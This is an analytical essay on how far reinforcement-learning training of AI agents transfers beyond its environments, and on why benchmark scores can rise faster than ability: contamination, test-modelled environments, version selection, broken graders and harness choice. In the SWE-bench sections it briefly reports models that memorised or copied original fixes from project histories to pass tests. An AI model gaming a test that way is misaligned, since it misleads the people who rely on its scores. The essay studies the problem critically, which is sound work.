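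| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the other environments, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. For the smaller model, the ratio was about 0.07. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 cross-environment comparisons, so a small amount of general ability does transfer.

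Training on SearchQA improved the model's performance on WebShop more than on SearchQA itself, and Xi and colleagues give a reason. The untrained model pastes the shopper's whole request into the search bar and gets irrelevant products. Training on SearchQA teaches it to pick out the key details, search for those, and read the results. This skill is useful anywhere with a search box, but it doesn't seem to help elsewhere. After the same training, the model did 9.8 points worse at household tasks.

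ALFWorld is hard to transfer to, partly because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent that gets the format slightly wrong can't learn what to correct. BabyAI is easy to transfer to, and training in any of the other environments raised the score there. How well a training source appears to transfer may therefore depend on which targets the researchers chose.

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment after another, and it lost very little of its earlier performance. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. After training in all five environments in turn, it did about as well as a model trained on a random mixture of them.

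This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add skills to a model, but it is weaker evidence about skills the developer never added. Xi and colleagues examined those by training models in two environments and testing them in the other three. Training in a second environment often improved performance in a third, but not reliably. Models that started with WebShop and continued with SearchQA, ALFWorld or BabyAI gained between 10 and 16 points on TextCraft, compared with 7 from WebShop alone. But all three pairings that started with TextCraft did worse on ALFWorld. The order of training also made a difference. Models trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than models trained in the reverse order.

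### Why training on BabyAI hurt

BabyAI was the only training environment that lowered the larger model's average score on the other environments, by 3.2 points. The whole loss came from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Scores on the other three environments rose by an average of 1.8 points.

Xi and colleagues blame BabyAI's interface, which gives the agent a list of the actions it can take at each step. They argue that the model comes to depend on this list, loses some of its ability to reason over many steps, and then fails in environments that don't supply one. The smaller model's results don't fit this explanation well. It went through the same training with the same list, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

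A student project at Stanford tested the explanation by training two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI. One copy saw the list of valid actions at every turn, and the other saw only a fixed set of example actions. If the list caused the poor transfer, the second copy should have done better on other tasks. The two copies scored almost the same on BabyAI (0.321 and 0.323, up from 0.273), and both scored 0.013 on ALFWorld, the same as the untrained model.

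Two further checks supported this conclusion. When the students removed the list from BabyAI at test time, the score fell to 0.273 for the copy trained with the list and 0.281 for the copy trained without it. The untrained model's score fell further, to 0.188, so training had made the model less dependent on the list. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld did not help either copy.

The students blame the structure of the tasks instead. In BabyAI, going straight to a visible object and acting on it usually succeeds. Household tasks require searching several places and keeping track of what has changed. In one ALFWorld game, the trained model had to heat an apple. It opened the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato, and got stuck trying to put it in the microwave. As in Pang and Wang's experiment, a model may keep using a strategy that suited its training tasks even where it no longer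 works.

The project doesn't settle what happened in WebShop, because the sharp drop there occurred in the larger model and the students tested neither that model nor that environment. A score of 0.013 on 80 games is a single success, so any further harm could not have shown up in ALFWorld. Their training also raised the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with 25 for the same model in Xi and colleagues' work. The results count against the idea that the model learns to rely on the list, but they don't rule it out for a model with far more training. Nobody has yet repeated the WebShop test without the list.

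### Realistic and varied environments

If agents learn the quirks of their training environment, a developer can respond by making it resemble real work or by generating many different tasks. Two projects from 2026 report that these approaches help.

Mehta (2026), in *Corecraft*, trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support operation, using tasks from experts and detailed marking rubrics. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, beating Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and roughly level with GPT-5.1 (36.86%). It also gained 4.5 points on BFCL Parallel, which tests making several software calls at once, and 7.4 points on τ²-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), the longer paper on the project, reports that the model has 357 billion parameters and that the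 project used 1,000 training tasks and 150 held-out ones.

The held-out tasks are a random sample from the same simulated company, so that gain, equivalent to about 17 of the 150 tasks, shows transfer only to new tasks in a familiar setting. The outside benchmarks are better evidence, with transfer ratios of about 0.4 and 0.65, far above Xi and colleagues' averages. But these benchmarks are also closer to the training tasks than Xi and colleagues' targets were, since one is another customer-service simulation and the other tests the tool calls that such work consists of. Mehta credits realism, variety and expert rubrics for the transfer. Separating their effect from that of task similarity would require training a second copy of the model for equally long in a cruder simulation of the same work.

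In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated varied training tasks without human labour. One language model writes a task for a computer terminal, such as sorting log files or repairing a configuration, then builds the starting state and a test for the finished result. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline discards the tasks it never solves, about half of the total. The team trained three models on the remaining 3,255 tasks, with a reward of 1 if the final test passed and 0 otherwise. TerminalBench 2.0 is a set of harder terminal tasks that people wrote.

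| Model | Held-out generated tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% to 18.2% | 0.0% to 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% to 53.3% | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation training on terminal work | 42.6% to 59.0% | 1.1% to 6.7% |

TerminalBench has 89 tasks, so the gain in the middle row amounts to one more solved task and the gain in the bottom row to five. Gandhi and colleagues call the gains on this benchmark substantial, which they are in relative terms. The Qwen2.5 model gained 42.6 points on generated tasks but 1.2 on the human-written ones, although both kinds use the same terminal.

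The failures help explain the gap. The best model repeated the same commands in a loop on 39% of the tasks it never solved and ran out of turns on 26%, with some tasks in both groups. On the rest, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in specialised fields it knew too little about, such as code-breaking and bioinformatics. After a first error, 49% of the commands in successful attempts were distinct, compared with 18% in attempts that looped. Reinforcement learning on terminal tasks had not taught the model to try something else when stuck, and could not supply missing knowledge of biology.

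Gandhi and colleagues conclude that simple reinforcement learning works once the number of environments grows. Their main comparison is between trained and untrained models, which doesn't isolate the effect of adding environments. Comparing a model trained on 300 tasks with one trained on 3,000, using the same amount of compute, would isolate it.

### Skills one at a time, or breadth that generalises

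Laboratories are nevertheless investing heavily in environments, and an industry now builds them. A supplier copies a website or office application, writes tasks for it, and adds a program or rubric to mark the results. *Endless Terminals* describes environments as the bottleneck for agents that improve through training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, describes laboratories as intensely focused on scaling reinforcement learning.

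Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews, took this spending as a sign of weakness in December 2025. He pointed to companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or to make financial models in a spreadsheet. A new employee doesn't rehearse every program in advance, because people pick up unfamiliar software on the job. If models could soon do the same, he argued, rehearsing these skills now would be pointless. That laboratories do it anyway suggests that skills still have to go in one by one. (Patel's larger argument is about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment.)

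When Patel interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in February 2026, he asked why laboratories would build training environments for particular skills, such as using the messaging program Slack. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a written summary of the conversation, Amodei replied that the aim is to give models broad exposure, not to cover every skill. He drew a comparison with pretraining, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalized poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a numerical pattern in its prompt, a crude form of linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path from narrow tasks to broad ones.

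The spending is consistent with both views. A laboratory that expected broad generalisation within two years would still want its current model to handle spreadsheets, because customers pay for that now. Patel's inference is stronger against anyone who believes human-like learning is only months away.

One weakness of Amodei's analogy is that breadth is harder to achieve in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A single web crawl covers nearly everything people write about, but each reinforcement learning task needs a starting state, a goal and a way to mark the result. Automatic generation reduces this work, but so far it tends to multiply tasks within one setting. The 3,255 terminal tasks share one interface, much as Procgen's 100,000 levels could belong to one game. A developer could therefore have a million tasks whose breadth is still closer to that of GPT-1's training data than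 GPT-2's.

Results from programming contests give the broad view some support. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The specialist, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and used a hand-designed procedure that generated thousands of programs, grouped them by behaviour and chose which to submit. Within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it placed around the 49th percentile of contestants. The later general model, o3, had no such procedure and scored above the gold-medal threshold under the same limit. It had learned during training to write a simple, slow program and use it to check its faster one.

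This is evidence that training can replace hand-designed strategies. It's weaker evidence of transfer between subjects, because o3 was a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning, and that training included a lot of code. Patel could accept the result without changing his mind, since a model that has practised programming extensively should be good at programming contests.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

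The two views predict different results for the following experiment. Suppose a laboratory trains copies of one base model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, keeping the total amount of training equal, and tests each copy on 50 unseen kinds. If models learn skills one by one, performance on an unseen kind should stay low unless the training set includes a close match. If broader training builds general skills, performance should rise across most of the 50 as the number of training kinds grows, including on those with no close match. Neither of two earlier studies shows what would happen with 1,000 kinds. Xi and colleagues' experiments cover only one to five environments, and the gameplay study that Luo and colleagues describe found limited gains in distant worlds even as diversity increased.

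A cheaper test would be to leave every spreadsheet task out of a laboratory's usual training mixture and then measure how well the model uses spreadsheets. A small loss of skill compared with the usual model would favour Amodei's view, and a large loss would favour Patel's. Laboratories could also measure how quickly a model learns new environments. If training on a broad range of tasks helps as it did in pretraining, the model should need far fewer attempts to learn the hundredth environment than the tenth.

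Laboratories may have run such tests, but they don't publish the mixtures of tasks on which they train their frontier models, so outsiders can't tell from the finished models how far the training transferred. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If that is right, reinforcement learning improved one model across a very wide range of tasks. But the scores would look the same whether training on a moderate number of environments generalised widely or OpenAI trained on something close to most of those tasks, perhaps including environments modelled on the benchmarks themselves.

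## Why benchmark scores can rise faster than ability

A developer can raise a benchmark score by making a model more capable or by preparing it for that particular test. Suppose the score is the sum of ability and preparation, and a round of training adds 2 points of ability and 10 points of preparation. The benchmark score rises by 12 points, but the score on a new test of the same ability, which nobody has prepared the model for, rises by only 2.

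Goodhart's law predicts that when a benchmark becomes a target, scores can rise faster than ability, even if nobody cheats. The training data, the choice of training tasks, and the choice of which version to release can each raise a model's score without an equal gain in ability. A faulty grader can also make a score misleading, and changes to the software around the model can alter it.

### Test questions in the training data

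SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model changes the code to fix a real problem from a written description, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The projects are public, so the original fixes may be in a model's training data. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identifier.

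A model that can recall a fix when asked about it may not use it during the test. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark. The best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory of those tasks could be enough to explain the rise, but it may not be the cause, because earlier models may have solved many of the same tasks.

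### Environments modelled on the tests

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any test questions, by training it on similar tasks. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered this as an explanation for why models do so well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, may introduce a second one and then bring back the first (Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*).

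Developers have to choose which reinforcement learning environments to build, whereas pretraining uses nearly all the available text. Sutskever thinks they take inspiration from the evaluations, often inadvertently, because they want the model to score well at release. Patel replied that this makes the human researchers the real reward hackers.

Sutskever's explanation also depends on his view that models generalise poorly. Suppose training on imitations of a test raises the test score by 10 points. With a transfer ratio of 0.08, the average that Xi and colleagues found between agent environments, other tasks would improve by 0.8 points. With a ratio of 0.65, as in Corecraft's best result, they would improve by 6.5 points, so building environments around the evaluations would do much less harm.

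He offered no data, and he also suggested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. That explanation fits the terminal agents that looped in Gandhi and colleagues' study at least as well as the first.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in a test, solve them and check the solutions with a verifier. Training the model on the successful reasoning and repeating the process can produce millions of examples, enough to cover most of the puzzles the test might contain. The winning team in the foundation's 2025 competition, from NVIDIA, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters, using generated puzzles and further training during the test. The rules allowed this, but the score doesn't show that the small model had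 become broadly capable.

The foundation believes that frontier models have had similar preparation, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but weaker evidence of deliberate preparation, because ARC's public puzzles are on the web.

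### Training on the test itself

If reinforcement learning mainly taught a model the answers to particular questions, training on the test questions themselves should give it a large advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured this advantage. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the oracle, on its test questions, then gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

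(oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) ÷ oracle's score

On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 68.8% before this training, 74.04% after training on the training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions. Across four benchmarks and two sizes of model, the gap ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. For copies that learned by imitation, it ranged from 4.7% to 36%. (Two of the imitation oracles' scores, on a set of healthcare questions, match the untrained models' scores to two decimal places, which suggests an error in one of the tables. The range is the same without them.)

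One likely reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning a model gets feedback only on whether its answer was right, while in imitation it gets a solution to copy. If so, a leaked test question inflates scores less in reinforcement learning than in imitation or pretraining, at least over training runs of this length.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions are no longer enough to test generalisation. The result can also be seen as good news, because the gain carried over in full to new questions from the same source. But it can't show whether the model became better at reasoning or only at that kind of question, because the gap between scores on old and new questions would be small either way.

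They therefore ran three stress tests. In the first, they grouped problems by meaning and trained models on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one group. They tested the models on five sets of 80 problems, each set further from that centre than the last. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model size | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
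|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The losses on the farthest set are two or three problems out of 80, too few to show that training did harm. In both models, the gain shrank steadily with distance, which is better evidence that part of it was specific to the training problems.

The second test compared five models, each trained on one difficulty level of MATH. Their average scores over all levels were almost the same, despite a large difference in how well their training transferred between levels. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

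The third test changed mathematical rules, for example by stating that addition comes before multiplication, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the new rule. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. But they report no score on the altered problems for the model before reinforcement learning, so that training may not have contributed to the drop.

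### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers can train several versions of a model and release the one that scores highest. Suppose the versions' ability has a variance of 1 and their preparation for the test has a variance of 3, and the two are independent and normally distributed. If a version's score is L points above the average, its expected lead in ability is

L × 1 / (1 + 3) = L / 4

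When a version leads by 8 points, on average 2 of those points come from greater ability and 6 from better preparation for the test, so its lead shrinks to about 2 points on a fresh test. The lead shrinks because the developer chose the version using a measure that mostly reflected preparation, even though no version became worse and nobody trained on the test.

Luck also inflates scores when developers pick the highest-scoring of several model versions. If a version has a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of ten equally able versions would then score, on average, about 3.4 points above its true level.

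To measure this effect in a released model, an outsider would need the rejected versions' scores and fresh scores for all of them. The practice is easier to see in research. In one experiment, for each model, Chen and colleagues kept the saved version that scored highest on a balanced set of MATH problems, then reported its accuracy on the same set. The reported scores are probably a little too high, although every model had the same advantage.

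Choosing a system by its score on a public test can also fail because the hidden test is different. According to ARC Prize, one successful entrant in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

### Flawed graders

OpenAI also examined the tests used to grade solutions in SWE-bench Verified. It chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that were not in the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution fails if it gives that function another name. Other tests checked for features that the description did not include.

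These flaws lower scores, so at first they make models look less capable than they are. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge can't pass any of them, its highest possible score is 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Progress beyond that level would come mostly from remembering or guessing what the tests require, rather than from better programming.

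OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check classified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about one programmer's separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% were unsolvable.

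The engineers' figure includes 9.4% of tasks whose main flaw was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other 24.7% had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. If correct solutions always failed those tasks, no model could score above about 75% without cheating. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed some of them. It may have guessed well, since strict tests don't reject every correct solution. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

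Even so, the broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. If models had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them, the score would have risen by 34.1 points, but it rose by 57. At least 22.9 points must have come from tasks that the engineers considered sound, though preparation could still account for some of that gain.

### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

An audit of tasks that models fail won't find tests that are too lenient. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied this problem in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch without being told whether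 a person or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores on average. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

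Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests because of style or the project's coding standards. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. The tests check less than a maintainer does, so this gap between passing the tests and being accepted would exist even if the developer hadn't prepared the model for the benchmark.

A constant gap between test scores and approval rates would mean that scores overstate usefulness, but not that they rise faster than usefulness does. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. METR estimated that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it included only models that were state of the art on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

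The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory during a test. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same. OpenAI found that the harness had a large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules and goal of each game. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn.

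OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarised older parts of the history. It also wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its settings are good, but it uses the same settings in its own products, so the higher score is more informative for people who use those products.

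A harness can also contain a person's solution to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on other games. On a version of one of these other games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of the researchers' harnesses. On another, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. That is a little too strong, because the researchers had targeted neither game and the harness still seems to have worked on one of them.

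A harness that keeps a model's notes and reasoning should help with almost any long task, while one that gives instructions for solving a type of game helps only with that type. Both raise the score, so a comparison between models is fair only when they use the same harness.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can affect an apparent trend. These are scores on games that the foundation keeps hidden from developers.

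| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Launch set-up | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is still 54.9 points, so the difference in harness can't account for most of the reported gap.

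The scoring formula exaggerates differences between slow and fast learners. For each level a model completes, it divides a typical human's number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs four times as many moves as the human scores 6% for the level, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that matches the human scores 100%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a model that uses five times the human's moves. A model can therefore become steadily faster at learning for some time while its score stays near zero, and then appear to improve suddenly.

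ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It tracked objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. The hidden games were harder than the 25 public ones and designed to be different from them, so Astra could not have succeeded by memorising the public games.

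Developers could still prepare for the hidden games by generating and training on thousands of similar ones, because the hidden games share a format with the public ones: a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours, a handful of actions, and levels that start easy and then combine what the player has learned. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A well-practised skill might produce this result, although Astra could still work through problems in its visible notes.

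Both accounts may be partly right. Like DeepMind's AdA agent, Astra may have learned to explore new tasks of one kind by practising on many generated ones. That would be real transfer, but perhaps only to games of this type. Astra's 75% pass rate on Aggarwal and Welleck's paused games somewhat supports the broader account, because those games did not come from the ARC Prize Foundation. This evidence would be stronger if earlier models' scores on the paused games showed that Astra's gain was as large as on ARC-AGI-3.

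ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which a shared ability would explain. If preparation for individual tests explained most of the progress, scores should rise at different times, depending on what each developer had worked on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. That number can summarise the results well only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others.

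The earlier figures show how strong this argument is. Suppose ability again has a variance of 1 and preparation for each test has a variance of 3. If preparation for one test is unrelated to preparation for another, scores on the two tests have a correlation of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Under the same assumption of unrelated preparation, a correlation of 0.75 would imply that ability accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores.

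A developer that can afford training environments for programming can probably afford them for maths and office work too. Suppose ability contributes 1 unit of variance to each test's scores and preparation contributes 3, of which 2 come from an overall effort that affects every test equally. The correlation between scores on two tests is then (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75, although ability accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Scores that rise together could therefore reflect shared ability, shared preparation, or both. Comparing models from different years makes the two harder to separate, because newer models are likely to be both more able and better prepared.

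A better test would use tasks that developers have not prepared for. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, suggested hiding two very different benchmarks, such as routine office work and video games, and checking whether models improve at both at the same time. But he acknowledged that a laboratory might happen to buy a training environment similar to one of the hidden benchmarks.

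Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark comes closer to such a test. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy it can run, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark with colleagues at Epoch and METR, expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the tasks before its release. They rebuilt one program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls the estimate extremely speculative.

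Developers could not have trained on MirrorCode's tasks as a set before its release, so its results are good evidence of ability beyond the established benchmarks. Models could still be relying on memory, because the source code of some of the original programs is public. The tasks specify exactly what the program must do, and the model can check its work against a working copy of the original at any time. That makes them much like the tasks developers use to train models with verifiers.

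### Scores on paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure performance on paid work, and both use human graders. Experts in many occupations wrote the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval privately, so models are less likely to have seen them. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale and the Center for AI Safety, uses real projects from the freelance platform Upwork. Its graders judge whether a client who had accepted the human's work would probably accept the model's too.

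By early 2026, models were close to the maximum score on GDPval but far below it on the Remote Labor Index, according to Epoch AI. Burnham described failures on the Remote Labor Index as dramatic. In one test, a model asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. These descriptions predate Astra, so newer models may do better.

The contrast between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index doesn't refute the idea of a shared ability, because one test can be harder than the other. Most of the index requires visual or other multimedia output, so a model could fail because it draws badly even if it understands the client's request. The evidence against a shared ability would be stronger if the models that led on GDPval did not also lead on the index, or if years of progress on one brought no progress on the other.

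A high GDPval score may be weaker evidence about employment than the benchmark's name suggests. Adamczewski pointed out that OpenAI had presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics did not seem to reflect the models' progress. Burnham thought it would have been foolish to expect automation from tasks of this kind. He cited a colleague's comparison with fixing bugs, which AI systems now do for many programmers without having replaced them. In GDPval, the model receives a clear request and the documents it needs, and returns a finished document, whereas an employee often has to find out which documents matter and whether anyone needs the report.

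## Why skill at tests may not become skill at research

Exam questions are known to have answers that candidates can reach in the time allowed, but researchers have no such guarantee. They have to find a question, work out what would answer it, and decide whether to carry on when nothing works. A model that excels at exams has practised only part of this. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of apparent solutions to open maths problems, while other researchers gave agents two questions about AI to investigate. The agents wrote all the necessary code but made little progress on either question.

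### What an exam problem exercises

Suppose an agronomist wonders whether a soil bacterium slows a wheat disease. She first decides whether the question is worth a season's work. She then designs and runs a test, perhaps by treating a randomly chosen half of her plots. Next, she judges whether the difference she sees comes from the bacterium or from better drainage. Finally, she decides whether to publish, run another season or drop the idea. In mathematics, a researcher chooses an approach to the problem instead of designing a test, but the other stages are much the same.

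| Stage | What an exam problem exercises |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing, because the examiner chose it |
| Designing a test | Picking a method, usually from a syllabus of methods that work |
| Carrying it out | Nearly everything |
| Judging the result | Looking for slips, but not asking whether the result is new or matters |
| Knowing when to stop | Very little, because an answer exists and the clock sets the limit |

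The games and coding tests that developers use for training exercise roughly the same skills as exams. An agent in a long game decides when to abandon a plan, but the rules define what counts as winning.

### Multiplying the stages

A simple calculation shows why exam skill could improve a great deal without much effect on research. Suppose a model carries out its work correctly 95% of the time, designs a sound test 90% of the time and judges the result correctly 90% of the time. It stops at a sensible point only 50% of the time, and only 30% of the questions it chooses are worth answering. If a project needs all five, its chance of success is

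0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12

Perfecting the three stages that exams test would raise this only to 0.15. Doubling the success rate at choosing questions, from 30% to 60%, would raise it to 0.23.

The numbers are invented, and multiplying them is often the wrong model. It assumes the stages are independent, but a well-chosen question tends to be easier to test and its result easier to judge. It also treats each stage as pass or fail, but a very good question can make up for clumsy experiments, and a few exceptional results may be worth more than hundreds of sound ones.

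Repeated attempts change the odds even more. By the pass@k formula, a chance of about 12% on each project gives about a 71% chance of at least one success in ten. This helps only if someone can tell which project succeeded. In some fields a verifier can do that easily, but in others it takes an expert.

People can also take over the stages where the model is weak. If a researcher chooses the question and decides when to stop, the model's chance of doing its part correctly is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%. A model that is a poor independent researcher could therefore still be a very useful assistant.

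### Two students of competitive programming

In an interview with Patel, Sutskever compared two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks today's models are like the first student, but with even more practice, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations.

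Patel asked what the other student had instead of all that practice. Sutskever called it the "it" factor and said he had known an undergraduate who had it.

The story is persuasive because we know how much each student practised. Take the earlier model of a score as ability plus preparation, and suppose each tenfold increase in hours of practice adds 10 points. Practice then adds 40 points for the student with 10,000 hours and 20 for the student with 100. If both score 90, their abilities are 50 and 70. The student with 100 hours is the better bet, but the calculation gives no reason to think the extra 9,900 hours harmed the other student. The difference in ability matters to an employer who wants the better programmer, but a developer deciding whether to train on more contest problems should care about the effect of the practice itself.

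The same sum explains why tests can work well for people. If every candidate has practised for 50 to 200 hours, practice accounts for at most 6 points of the difference between any two, so a gap of 20 points must mostly reflect ability. Most candidates have also spent years on other subjects, and those who learn one quickly tend to learn others quickly. The exam measures a small but fair sample of what they know. Neither condition holds for a model whose developer has trained it on millions of problems like those in the exam.

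### What happens to people who win contests or play games

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule tested whether contest results predict research output by following 4,711 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. Compounded over ten points, this is about 29% more publications and 55% more citations.

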